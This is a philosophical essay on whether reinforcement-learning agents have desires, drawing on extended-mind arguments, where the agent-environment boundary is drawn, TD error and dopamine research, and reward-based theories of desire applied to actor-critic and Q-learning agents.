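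The learner easily meets the condition of automatic acceptance, because it corrects its estimates with whatever number arrives, but this may not be enough to make the reward function part of the agent. In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler imagines a woman called Elsa whose conscious beliefs are controlled by a demon. The demon never rests, and Elsa gets his beliefs without effort and cannot resist them. She gave him control willingly, because she mistook him for a virtuous creature. Elsa seems to meet all of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, yet when she wonders whether a demon controls her thoughts, she is wondering about something outside herself.

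A designer's reward function resembles Elsa's demon in that the agent cannot refuse what it sends. But people cannot refuse their inborn rewards either, and nobody thinks of a sweet tooth as an alien force. The demon probably seems alien because he has purposes of his own, as designers do, and can change what he does to Elsa whenever those purposes change.

The cheese agent never endorsed its reward function, so it fails the condition of past endorsement. This may not matter much for desire, since nobody consciously approves of hunger before feeling it. However, *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) argues that dropping the condition would give people too many beliefs. Otto can ring directory enquiries at any time and accepts whatever number the operator gives him, so he would already have a belief about the phone number of everyone listed. If we keep the condition,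 an entry in Otto's notebook counts as a belief because of an act of conscious endorsement in his head, and the notebook begins to look like a tool that an ordinary mind uses.

Counting an outside reward function as part of the agent raises a similar problem, because a single scoring program can train a thousand agents at once. If it were part of each of them, they would all share one desire, rather than each having its own desire for the same thing. Gertler raises this problem for belief by imagining that Otto shares his notebook with a twin, Ingo. She finds it deeply troubling that two minds could overlap, because people seem to have access to their own mental states that nobody else has.

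### Connection and membership

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring that an object is part of a mind from the fact that it interacts closely with one. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy, and they illustrate it with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerves interact closely with the muscles they control, but they are not parts of those muscles. Rupert gives a similar example from history. Nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Similarly, one may need to know about the reward function to understand why a trained agent heads for the cheese, but this does not make the function part of the agent.

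Clark replies, in a passage quoted on the blog The Bounds of Cognition (2010), that it makes almost no sense to ask whether a single part, such as a pencil or a neuron, is "cognitive". One has to ask whether the part belongs to a system that thinks. Piredda denies that there is any fallacy. In her view, looking at what interacts with what is the right way to find out where a cognitive system ends, if one also has some minimal idea of what makes a system cognitive. She points out that nerves and muscles form a single neuromuscular system, even though neither is part of the other.

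Close interaction with an agent can't be enough to make something part of it. In reinforcement learning, the doorway determines the agent's next state as surely as the reward function determines its next reward, so if close interaction were enough, the doorway would be part of the agent too. The reward theory can supply the extra requirement that Piredda's approach needs, because the reward function, unlike the doorway, helps produce learning signals.

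Adams and Aizawa propose a different requirement, that a cognitive process must involve some content that doesn't depend on convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people have agreed it does, whereas a thought can be about a tree without any such agreement. A simple reward function might check whether the agent's position matches a certain pair of numbers, and those numbers stand for the cheese only because the programmer decided they would.

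Piredda replies that defenders of the extended mind can accept this requirement, since they never claimed that every part of a cognitive process must have content of its own. Otto's brain has such content, so his notebook need not. This reply works better for Otto than for the cheese agent, because everyone agrees that Otto already has beliefs and desires, and the dispute is over how far they extend. It is an open question whether the cheese agent's learner has any content of its own, and hence whether there is a mind to extend.

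Rupert also argues that cognitive scientists can explain the same facts more cautiously by saying that minds depend heavily on their surroundings but do not include them. If the two accounts explain the facts equally well, he thinks we should prefer the one that departs less from established theory. In reinforcement learning, the cautious account is the textbook one, which explains how agents learn while treating the reward function as outside the agent. A reward theorist might reply that only the extended account explains what the agent wants, but this assumes that the agent wants something.

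### Why memory is easier to extend than desire

A change to Otto's notebook changes where he walks the next time he consults it. Clark and Chalmers use this to distinguish their view from the older one that meanings depend on a person's history and surroundings. On the older view, those outside factors need not affect present behaviour. After training, a reward function is more like those historical factors, since changing it need not change what the agent does.

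Suppose the designer moves the +1 reward from the cheese to leaving from the start square. A trained agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will still walk to the cheese. Its estimate for stepping onto the cheese shrinks with each visit but stays above 0, its learned estimate for leaving, so it will never discover the new reward unless it sometimes acts at random.

A reward theorist can reply that this is the wrong test, because on the reward theory the defining role of desire is to drive learning, not to prompt action. On that view, the parity principle gives some reason to count an outside reward function as part of the agent. Suppose two programs differ only in whether the rule that gives +1 for reaching the cheese is in the game's file or the learner's. They learn the same things and behave identically. If the program with the rule in the learner's file desires cheese,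 it is hard to see why the other doesn't.

But besides a rule that produces learning signals, Schroeder requires that the creature be able to represent the cheese and that the signals come from using this ability. In both programs, the rule reads the agent's position directly from the game's memory, and the learner may have nothing that represents cheese. Moving the rule into the learner's file would not give the learner this ability. So the parity principle is a good reason to ignore where the rule is, but it doesn't show that either program has a desire.

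Some experiments now test whether reinforcement learning agents can keep their memories outside themselves. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that the agent made a particular different observation earlier. For example, a reader folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the folded page, she can be certain that she saw it unfolded before.

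Their main theorem concerns a history $H$ that contains $m$ observations, including an artifact and the earlier observation it guarantees. Removing that earlier observation leaves a shorter history $H'$, which carries just as much information about the next observation, $O_{t+1}$:

$$\mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H) = \mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H')$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. In the proof, the information in $H$ equals the information in $H'$ plus whatever the removed observation adds. That observation adds nothing, because the artifact is still in $H'$ and determines what the observation was. An agent that can see the artifact therefore has one less thing to remember.

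Martin and colleagues then trained agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with a reward of +1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Each agent saw only the squares around it, and some could also see a path marked on the ground. The simplest agents estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels they saw, and the number of weights measured their capacity. An agent with 16 weights per action and no path reached the goal about 184 times on average over its lifetime. With the shortest path visible, it reached the goal about 6,467 times, compared with 1,921 times for an agent with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the smaller agent had moved up to 48 weights' worth of memory into its environment.

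Calling this result "memory" is a stretch, because the agent followed a path that the experimenters had drawn to a goal it had not yet found.

Another of their experiments is closer to Otto's case, because the agents left a fading trail as they moved. Among agents with 256 weights, those that left a trail reached the goal about 7,599 times, and those that didn't reached it 6,842 times. The standard errors were 284 and 452, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Martin and colleagues instead compare the agents that left a trail with larger agents, which had 400 weights and no trail, and find a statistically significant difference. But the larger agents reached the goal only 6,434 times, fewer than the smaller agents without a trail, so the extra weights were not helping them.

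Even if these agents have external memories, it doesn't follow that they have external desires. In all the experiments, the reward is still a number from outside the agent. In the abstract of a talk for UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, Martin says the boundary is more porous than people assume "at least with respect to memory".

One could try to adapt the method to reward by removing the reward function and seeing what the agent loses. An agent learns nothing if the reward function is removed before training, but its behavior may not change at all if the function is removed afterwards. On this test, the reward function would be indispensable or irrelevant to the agent depending on when it was removed.

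### How far the boundary can move

It is also unclear where the line between agent and environment is. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, gives the example of a program that learns to play video games from the screen. Programmers usually shrink the high-resolution screen image before the learning network processes it. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment, which then provides small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones.

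The choice of boundary can change the optimal value function, $Q^*(s,a)$, a basic quantity in the theory. It is the return expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. Jiang shows the effect of the boundary using a problem with two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one possible action. The action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and then the episode ends. The learner cannot tell A from B because its processing of the input discards the difference.

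If the processing is part of the agent, there are two states, and $Q^*$ is 1 in A and 0 in B. If the processing is part of the environment, there is one state with a random reward, and $Q^*$ is 0.5. The reward function also changes, because it gives the expected reward for an action in a state. The learner receives the same data and makes the same estimate of 0.5 either way.

The choice also affects what theorists can prove. A standard result guarantees that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ will do at least this well:

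$$v^{\hat\pi} \geq v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

Here $v^*$ is the best achievable average reward, 0.5. The coefficient $C$, which measures how well the data cover the possible actions, is 1, and the error from fitting the data, $\epsilon$, is 0. The term $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared gap between $Q^*$ and the learner's best available estimate. With one state, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is 0, so the guarantee is 0.5. With two states, it is 0.25, so the guarantee falls to $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$, which is worthless because no reward is below 0.

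Many algorithms are boundary invariant, meaning they behave the same wherever one draws the line between agent and environment. Fitted Q-iteration, the algorithm Jiang analyses in most detail, uses states only to produce estimates, and moving the line doesn't change those estimates. Some planning algorithms are different, because they repeatedly return to the current state to try out possible futures. Their results depend on whether they restore a game's entire memory or only the same sequence of screens. The entire memory can include the game's random number generator, which makes a game of chance completely predictable to the planner.

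Reward clipping raises the same issue for the reward itself. Designers of Atari-playing programs have often clipped the reward, so that any gain in score counts as +1 and any loss as −1. Suppose a game gives 10 points for a coin and 100 for a jewel. One route gives the player a coin on each of the next two steps, and the other gives a jewel on the next step and then nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the coins are worth $10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 19$ points and the jewel 100. After clipping, the coins are worth $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$ and the jewel 1, so a well-trained agent takes the coins.

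If the clipping is part of the environment, the agent is doing exactly what its reward function favours, but if the clipping is part of the agent, the reward function strongly favours jewels and the agent keeps choosing badly. Someone who identified the agent's desires with its reward function would therefore have to decide whether the clipping is part of the agent before saying whether the agent preferred jewels.

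A reward theorist doesn't have to decide where the agent's boundary lies. On that theory, how much the agent wants a thing depends on how much learning that thing drives, and the temporal-difference error uses the clipped reward. The jewel therefore drives no more learning than the coin, so if the agent wants either of them, it wants them equally.

### Whether a desire can depend on a modelling choice

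The reward theory can therefore avoid some of the arbitrariness, because the chain of causes that leads to a learning signal is the same on every description. The boundary still matters for deciding whose desire it is. Martin and colleagues define a bounded agent partly by the filter through which it receives its observations, but they also say that the filter is part of the environment, like a camera that a designer picks for a robot.

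Philosophers have proposed that an agent must, among other things, be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions and have goals. In 2025, David Abel and colleagues, working in reinforcement learning, argued that whether a system has any of these properties, and so whether it is an agent, depends on the frame of reference one adopts, which includes a choice of boundary. If they are right, the question of whether a reward function is inside the agent has no answer until someone specifies a frame.

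Whether a system has a desire could depend on where we draw its boundary and still be a matter of fact. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and in motion relative to the platform, and both are facts. Similarly, a system that includes the reward function might have a desire that the learner alone lacks.

Dependence on an observer is harder to accept for desire than for motion. Whether someone wants a cup of tea doesn't seem to depend on where an observer draws the agent's boundary. Gertler thinks a boundary of the mind should mark off the self, and a boundary that moved with the observer's purposes could not do that. Interpretationists can accept this dependence more easily, since they already hold that an organism's desires depend on which description makes the best sense of its behaviour.

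Clark and Chalmers think there may be no definite answer in intermediate cases, or that the answer may vary with the standards people use, but they deny that this makes Otto's case unclear. The reward function of a program in training looks like an intermediate case. It is always present and the learner always accepts what it sends, but the learner can't look things up in it and never endorsed it. Clark and Chalmers also suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If an agent has desires, altering its reward function might then amount to altering what it wants, so whether the function counts as part of the agent would be more than a question of vocabulary.

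Some ways of drawing the boundary between agent and environment are also better than others. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real thinking must be portable, and reply that the parts of a thinking system must be reliably connected but need not be in the head. The same standard could apply to reward. A robot with a built-in cheese detector carries it into every room, where it continues to drive the robot's learning, but a program that moves from one video game to another leaves the first game's scoring rule behind. This difference is a reason to count the detector as part of the robot and the scoring rule as part of the game, and it doesn't depend on how anyone writes down the problem.

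## The temporal-difference error and its likeness to dopamine

A standard learner computes its own temporal-difference error (TD error), wherever one draws the boundary between agent and environment. The reward may come from a game's scoring rule, but the learner compares it with its own earlier estimate. The error also plays the role Schroeder assigns to a learning signal, since it strengthens or weakens the dispositions that led to it. Someone who thinks these agents have desires could therefore grant that reward comes from outside and look for the desires in the error, or in whatever tends to produce it.

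### How an actor-critic agent learns

In the terminology of the course notes *Policy Gradient Methods*, an actor-critic method adjusts a policy directly and also learns a value function. The actor is the policy, and the critic holds the value estimates, $V(s)$. In a simple version, the actor stores a preference $h(s,a)$ for each action in each state and turns the preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{h(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{h(s,b)}}$$

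Each time step then goes as follows.

1. In state $S_t$, the actor picks an action $A_t$ at random according to these probabilities.
2. The environment returns a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$.
3. The critic computes the TD error, $\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$. (This $\delta$ has nothing to do with the distance in the set-point model.)
4. The critic corrects its estimate for the old state: $V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha \delta_t$.
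5. The actor changes its preference for the action it took: $h(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow h(S_t, A_t) + \beta \delta_t \, (1 - \pi(A_t \mid S_t))$. It moves its preference for every other action $b$ the opposite way, by $\beta \delta_t \, \pi(b \mid S_t)$.

In the cheese world, let both learning rates, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, be 0.5, and let every value and preference start at 0. The actor is then equally likely to go on or to leave. Suppose the agent happens to walk to the cheese in its first episode. When it reaches the doorway, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$, so nothing changes. When it steps onto the cheese, the error is $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. The critic raises the doorway's value to 0.5, and the actor's probability of stepping forward there rises from 0.5 to about 0.62.

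In the second episode the agent takes the same route. Reaching the doorway still brings no reward, but the error is now $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$, because the doorway now has a value of 0.5. The critic raises the value of the start square to 0.225, and the probability of going to the doorway rises to about 0.56. At the cheese the error is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, half the first episode's, and the doorway's value rises to 0.75.

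| Episode | Error on reaching the doorway | Error at the cheese | Value of the start afterwards | Value of the doorway afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| After many more | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The 0.45 is useful because it teaches the actor to go to the doorway, although the environment never rewards this. If someone takes the cheese away after the fourth episode and the agent steps forward, the error is $0 - 0.94 = -0.94$, and the actor becomes less likely to step forward again.

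### The recordings from monkeys

The best-known evidence that brains compute something like this error comes from recordings of single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed these recordings and compared them with the algorithm. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired a burst when the light came on and did not respond to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its resting rate exactly when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light, although no other cue marked that moment.

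The three results match the sign of the error, which is positive for an unpredicted reward, zero for a fully predicted one, and negative when a predicted reward is missing. The burst at the light corresponds to the error of 0.45 at the doorway. In the cheese world that error eventually disappears, because the start square comes to predict the doorway, but the burst persists because the monkeys could not predict when the light would come on.

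Schultz and colleagues report that between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons behaved this way. The neurons fired for a morsel of apple as well as for juice, but not for a puff of air to the hand or a drop of saline. They also fired for new stimuli that caught the animal's attention, usually only for the first few presentations. The simple algorithm does not explain this response. When the juice came half a second earlier or later than usual, the neurons again responded to it with a burst.

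To reproduce the timing, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the brain keeps a separate marker, with its own adjustable weight, for each moment after the light. They admit that virtually nothing was known about how a brain might do this. Because they made the assumption to account for the timing, the well-timed dip is weaker evidence for the model than the shift of the burst from juice to light, which the algorithm produces without any special assumption.

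They also point out that such a signal is limited because it is a single number. A burst for apple looks like a burst for juice, and an animal that learned from this number alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They infer that other parts of the brain must register what the reward was. If so, the burst cannot contain whatever makes wanting juice different from wanting apple.

### Evidence that dopamine causes learning

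The recordings show only that the neurons' firing correlates with prediction errors. Schultz and colleagues mention older evidence that dopamine affects behavior. Rats will press a bar to stimulate pathways associated with dopamine neurons, often in preference to food or sex, and animals on drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for a food pellet.

Tan describes a more specific experiment by Bao, Chan and Merzenich from 2001. They played rats a tone and then stimulated the dopamine region of the midbrain. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised to process that pitch better, but not when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there. So dopamine can drive learning, even when no action is involved. But any signal that strengthened recent activity would have had the same effect, whether or not it normally carries a prediction error.

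A phenomenon called blocking allows a better test. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. On the prediction-error account, the light already fully predicted the food, so there was no error to learn from. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used a laser to activate rats' dopamine neurons when the predicted reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, as one would expect if the stimulation had supplied the missing error.

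The rest of the algorithm is harder to find in the brain. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, describes dopamine neurons as sending a global signal to the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain, and to the frontal cortex. Modellers have often placed both the actor and the critic in the striatum. One common version puts the critic in the lower part and the actor in the upper part. Daphna Joel, Yael Niv and Eytan Ruppin reviewed such models in 2002 and concluded that the proposals for the critic relied on assumptions inconsistent with the known anatomy. The resemblance is therefore strongest for the error itself, and someone who hopes to find a desire in an agent's critic cannot rely on an agreed location for the critic in the brain.

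### Disputes over the prediction-error account

Schultz and colleagues described dopamine neurons as fairly uniform. More recent work suggests that they differ systematically and together encode the range of possible rewards as well as the average. Suppose the cheese is behind the doorway only half the time. A standard critic's estimate for the doorway settles around 0.5. An estimate that moves 0.4 of the way to the outcome after a positive error but only 0.1 of the way after a negative one settles around 0.8, and one with these rates reversed settles around 0.2. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported signs of such differences in mice, where neurons switched from a dip to a burst at different reward sizes.

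This extends the prediction-error account but raises a problem for a detail of the reward theory. Schroeder measures the strength of a desire by how much learning it would drive. If a single drop of juice produces a positive error in some neurons and a negative one in others, he needs a way to add them up.

Other findings have led some researchers to reject the standard account. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine helps animals learn what causes a reward by looking back from the reward to what came before it. In one of their tests, mice repeatedly got sugar water at unpredictable times, and their dopamine response to it grew with experience, which the standard account does not predict. In 2025 Lechen Qian and colleagues defended the standard account with an experiment that weakened the link between a cue and its reward by giving mice extra rewards. The response to the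 cue shrank if the extra rewards came without warning but not if they had a cue of their own. Qian and colleagues found that TD learning could explain this if the model represented the intervals between trials suitably, but that Jeong's model could not.

Pober declines to say which neurons realize desires until this dispute is settled. Schroeder's theory could probably survive either outcome, because a signal for learning causes is still a learning signal. Berridge's view, that dopamine makes things attractive instead of teaching the animal about them, threatens the theory more. If Berridge is right, the common cause of desire's usual effects in mammals would be a state of motivation, and the comparison with water and H₂O would favour something closer to the action-based theory.

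### Why the error itself is not a desire

If the TD error were the desire, a fully trained cheese agent would want nothing, because its error is 0 at every step. An agent that found the cheese by chance for the first time would want it a great deal. The monkeys would have stopped wanting juice once they knew how to get it and started wanting the light instead.

People keep wanting things they fully expect. Tan gives the example of someone who has always slept in a comfortable bed and takes it for granted. After ten nights without it, she finds her own bed immensely pleasurable, but the pleasure fades as she gets used to it again. Her pleasure rises and falls much as a TD error would, while her desire for a comfortable bed need not have changed at any point.

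Arpaly and Schroeder explain such cases by saying that pleasure represents a net change in the satisfaction of one's desires. The error therefore resembles pleasure more than desire. Morillo identifies dopamine activity with pleasure, but Tan argues against this because rats with severe damage to their dopamine neurons still seem to enjoy sugar.

An error also lasts only one time step, so Schroeder identifies a desire with a lasting arrangement instead. When the trained cheese agent eats the cheese, the +1 and the doorway's value of 1 cancel, so no positive signal results. But the +1 still enters the calculation, and if the agent moved suddenly to the cheese from somewhere it valued at 0, the error would be 1. The arrangement must therefore be defined as one that contributes a positive amount to the signal, whether or not the total is usually positive. In Schroeder's words, quoted by Pober,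 representations of the thing desired "will contribute to the production of reward signals".

On that reading, the standing arrangement is a much better candidate than the error. But this does not settle the question for an agent whose reward comes from outside. The agent's detection of the doorway contributes to the error through $\gamma V(S_{t+1})$, which the agent computes from its own state. The cheese ends the episode, so its value is 0 and it contributes only through $R_{t+1}$, which comes from the environment. The agent therefore has an internal state that helps produce a positive signal for the doorway, but no such state for the cheese.

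This result is odd because on Schroeder's theory the doorway is at most a means to the cheese, so the agent would desire the means without desiring the end. In the argument that a standard agent desires nothing, the claim that reward comes from outside the agent is supposed to show that no internal state makes anything a reward. The doorway may show that this inference needs more support, but the agent would still have no intrinsic desires.

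Schroeder also holds that the reward part of the signal represents nothing. As Pober explains it, a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it. The brain's measure of received reward cannot misrepresent how much reward the animal is getting, because on Schroeder's view it determines that amount. What a desire is for must therefore come from the perceptions and thoughts that trigger the signal.

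### Pober's revision

Schroeder and Arpaly tie desire to the reward a system is receiving now, roughly $R_{t+1}$. Pober ties it to the reward the system expects next, roughly $\gamma V(S_{t+1})$. He begins with two invented cases.

Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting, but she tries them at a dinner party to be polite and loves them. Homer loved a certain chocolate bar as a child. Years later he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it sickly. Marge expected little and received a lot, so her temporal-difference error was positive, while Homer's was negative. If desire follows received reward, then Marge wanted frog legs before she had tasted them, and Homer did not want the chocolate even as his mouth watered.

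Pober allows that Schroeder can reply that perhaps Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and did not know that frog legs do. Homer, likewise, may have wanted a certain taste and been wrong about where to find it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Marge acquired a new desire and that Homer really did want the chocolate, but he does not rest his theory on this intuition.

Pober's main argument concerns timing. Desire typically makes people try to get things, but the response to received reward comes too late to cause that effort. Expected reward rises earlier, as soon as the prospect of the thing comes to mind. He adds that a momentary urge is a lasting desire becoming active, so if the urge is a change in expected reward, the lasting desire must belong to the same part of the system.

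The argument from timing depends on how the system chooses its actions. In the actor-critic algorithm, the actor's preferences select the actions without using the critic's estimate. If one froze those preferences after training and deleted the critic, the agent would still walk to the cheese. Pober's argument fits an agent that compares the expected rewards of its options and picks the best. It may also fit animals, since Schultz and colleagues thought that changes in dopamine might influence choices directly as well as drive learning, but their evidence was preliminary.

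Pober's full definition is more demanding than one that equates desire with expectation. To desire juice, he says, is to be set up so that cues for juice, such as the light, can produce a learning signal. By this condition alone, the cheese agent's response to the doorway seems to count as part of a desire for cheese, but Pober also requires a real connection in the brain between the representation of the cue and the representation of what it predicts. The cheese agent's critic stores the number 1 for the doorway, with no record of what the 1 is for. It would store the same number if the doorway led to water.

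Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected a view like Pober's, arguing that predictions are true or false and desires are not. Pober replies that we should distinguish what a state represents from what a person ought to do with it. Someone who wants sunshine in Boston tomorrow and someone who believes there will be sunshine represent the same thing. If it rains, the believer should give up the belief, while the person who wants sunshine should use a weather-controlling machine if she had one.

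This is a good reply to the objection as stated, but it raises a new problem. If beliefs differ from desires in what happens to them when they don't match the world, then the critic's estimates are more like beliefs. When the cheese disappears, the algorithm lowers the doorway's value to fit the facts. Pober could answer that some desires do behave like this, and Homer's craving for the chocolate probably won't survive many more bars. It's harder to say the same of a parent's wish for a missing child to come home, which doesn't weaken a little each evening the child fails to appear.

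The choice between the two theories affects how much one blames an addict. Pober reads the neuroscience as showing that addictive drugs make the brain overestimate how rewarding they will be, without a matching change in the reward received. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that an addict's behaviour is partly driven by something other than the addict's desires, and that this reduces the blame. If Pober is right, the inflated expectation is itself a desire, so their argument for leniency fails, although he thinks there are probably other arguments for it.

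### Tan's argument that actor-critic agents have desires

Tan's 2019 undergraduate thesis in computer science and philosophy at Brown University, *Can machines have desires?*, applies the reward theory to the actor-critic design. Its example is CartPole, a standard test problem in which a program moves a cart along a track to keep a pole hinged on the cart upright. Under the reward theory, Tan has to show that the program can represent things and that it represents something as a reward.

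For the first part, Tan relies on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argued in a 2018 book that internal states have content because of the role they play in helping a system achieve something reliably. On his account, the system must produce the outcome across a range of inputs and conditions, and something must have stabilised this success, so that it is not an accident. The system must also contain internal states that correlate with relevant facts about the world, and it must use those correlations.

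Tan takes these conditions in turn. A trained agent keeps the pole up whichever way it starts to tip, whereas a program that always moved the cart to the right would succeed only if the hinge let the pole tip in just one direction. Learning from feedback has shaped the agent to do this, but nothing has shaped a ball bouncing around in a box to reach the hole, even if it always does eventually. Shea counts learning as well as natural selection as shaping of this kind, which matters for machines because they have no ancestors in the relevant sense.

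For the last condition, Shea gives a test in terms of probability. An internal state $F$ carries usable information about a fact $G$ if

$$P(G \mid F) > P(G)$$

or if the inequality goes the other way, and there is a single reason why. If the pole leans right half the time, and a certain reading in the agent goes with a rightward lean 95% of the time, the reading passes. The agent must also exploit the correlation, and the correlation must itself explain the agent's success. A frog's visual cells respond to small black things, but snapping at small black things is good for frogs only because many of them are nutritious flies.

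Tan then applies the test to the prediction error. In Tan's version, the error is $\delta = r - V_i$, where $r$ is the reward and $V_i$ is the reward the agent expected from action $i$. The error correlates perfectly with the difference between the two because the program calculates it that way. Following an argument Shea made in 2012, Tan gives the error two sorts of content. It indicates whether the reward was higher or lower than expected, and it directs the system to adjust its estimate by a certain amount. Shea calls such signals metarepresentational because they are about one of the system's own representations.

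One could instead say that the error represents the gap between the reward and its true average, which is a fact about the world rather than the agent. Tan replies that this gap would give no reason to change the estimate, because even a perfectly accurate estimate differs from the reward on most occasions. But the same is true of the gap between the reward and the agent's own estimate, so Tan's argument would also rule out that gap as a reason to change the estimate.

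Shea's conclusion looks right, even though Tan's defence of it does not work, and an example gives a better defence. Suppose the reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the agent's estimate is 0.2. The gaps between the reward and the estimate are 0.8 and −0.2, which average 0.3 and push the estimate up. The gaps between the reward and its true average are 0.5 and −0.5, which average 0, so an agent that used them would never correct its estimate.

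In the final step, Tan claims that $r$ represents something as a reward because of its position in the subtraction. A higher $r$ makes the error more positive and the action more likely. If the program subtracted $r$ from $V_i$ instead, the agent would learn to avoid reward. Tan cautiously concludes that such programs can plausibly have desires.

### Where the argument falls short

Tan's agent differs from the standard actor-critic. Its actor chooses by comparing $V_1$ and $V_2$, the expected rewards of moving the cart one way or the other, so the same numbers both forecast reward and drive the choice. In the standard algorithm, the actor has its own preferences, and the critic estimates the values of states. Tan's error also leaves out the value of the next state. In the cheese world, going to the doorway would therefore always bring a reward of 0 and an error of 0, and the agent would never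 learn to go there. It would also have nothing corresponding to the burst at the light, which is the most striking part of the likeness to dopamine. The problem doesn't show up in CartPole, because each push immediately makes the pole more or less upright. Replacing Tan's algorithm with the standard one would not damage the argument, since Shea's conditions don't depend on the simplification.

A more serious problem is where the reward comes from. Tan has the critic work out $r$ from the new position of the pole, but in the usual version of CartPole the environment supplies the reward, +1 for every step on which the pole has not fallen. The dispute was over whether anything inside the agent makes an outcome into a reward, and Tan's description assumes that something does. Tan can describe such a machine, which would resemble the robot with a cheese detector on board, but the conclusion then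 applies only to machines of that design and not to actor-critic programs in general.

Even if the critic does compute $r$, that number does not represent an upright pole, because a reward of 1 for balancing a pole is the same number as a reward of 1 for finding cheese. The reward theory requires a representation of the thing desired. If $r$ represented only reward, one could conclude at most that the agent desires reward. Schroeder also denies that received reward represents anything, so Tan's last step conflicts with the theory it is meant to support.

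Tan could use a better candidate than $r$. The agent receives a list of numbers describing its situation, one of which gives the angle of the pole. That number correlates with the actual angle, the agent uses it to keep the pole up, and learning has stabilised this use. By Shea's standards, it more plausibly represents something about the pole than $r$ does. If the critic computes the reward from this number, then the agent's representation of the pole as upright contributes to a positive learning signal, which is the arrangement that Schroeder identifies with a desire.

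If the reward comes from the simulator's record of the pole, the agent's representation of the angle does not help produce $r$. It still affects the error, but only through the critic's estimates, so the upright pole is in the same position as the doorway. Two CartPole programs could therefore balance the pole equally well, with identical errors at every step, yet the reward theory would attribute a desire for an upright pole to only one of them.

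## The learned value function

Those two CartPole programs differ only in where their reward comes from. Their critics can be identical, and each agent stores its critic's estimates internally and keeps them between episodes. If a learned estimate of future reward can be a desire, then the two programs want the same things when their critics are identical, regardless of which part computes the reward.

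### What a trained critic holds

A critic can hold two sorts of estimate. One is the state value, such as the trained cheese agent's 0.9 for the start square and 1 for the doorway. The other is the action value, which is the return to expect if the agent first takes a particular action in a state and follows its policy afterwards:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

For the trained cheese agent, the action values at the start are 0.9 for going to the doorway and 0 for leaving. At the doorway, they are 1 for stepping onto the cheese and 0 for leaving.

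To choose actions using state values, an agent also needs a policy or a world model, because it can know that the doorway has a value of 1 without knowing which move leads there. If it has action values instead, it can choose by comparing them. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this type, the agent keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random move.

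These estimates have many of the features one would expect of a desire. They come in degrees, and they last, whereas the TD error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. They remain even when the program is switched off, much as a sleeping person still wants things. In a Q-learning agent, they also control behaviour directly. If someone changed the estimate for stepping onto the cheese from 1 to −1, the agent would leave the next time it reached the doorway.

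The estimate changes with the agent's policy, which fits less well with treating it as the strength of a desire. The doorway had a value of 0.5 under the coin-flipping policy and has a value of 1 after training, although the cheese is the same. If the estimate were the strength of a desire, the agent would have come to want the doorway twice as much by getting better at using it. That is plausible for things people want as means, since a guitar is worth more to someone who can play it, but less plausible for things people want for their own sake.

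### Value as the basis of motivation

Many economists and neuroscientists think that people choose by valuing each option on a single scale and comparing the results. On this view, value is a common currency for apples, effort and delays. Sripada published a paper on the "valuationist model" of human agency in 2025 and argued for a common currency in 2026. Someone can accept that value explains choice without believing that people ultimately want value.

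Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, argues more broadly that the mind constantly and unconsciously assigns reward and value to what it perceives, does and feels, a process she calls valuation. These assignments depend on the person's goals and circumstances, so coffee has a high value in the morning and a low one at bedtime. In her view, the purpose of valuation is to let the mind select what to look at, what to remember and what to do.

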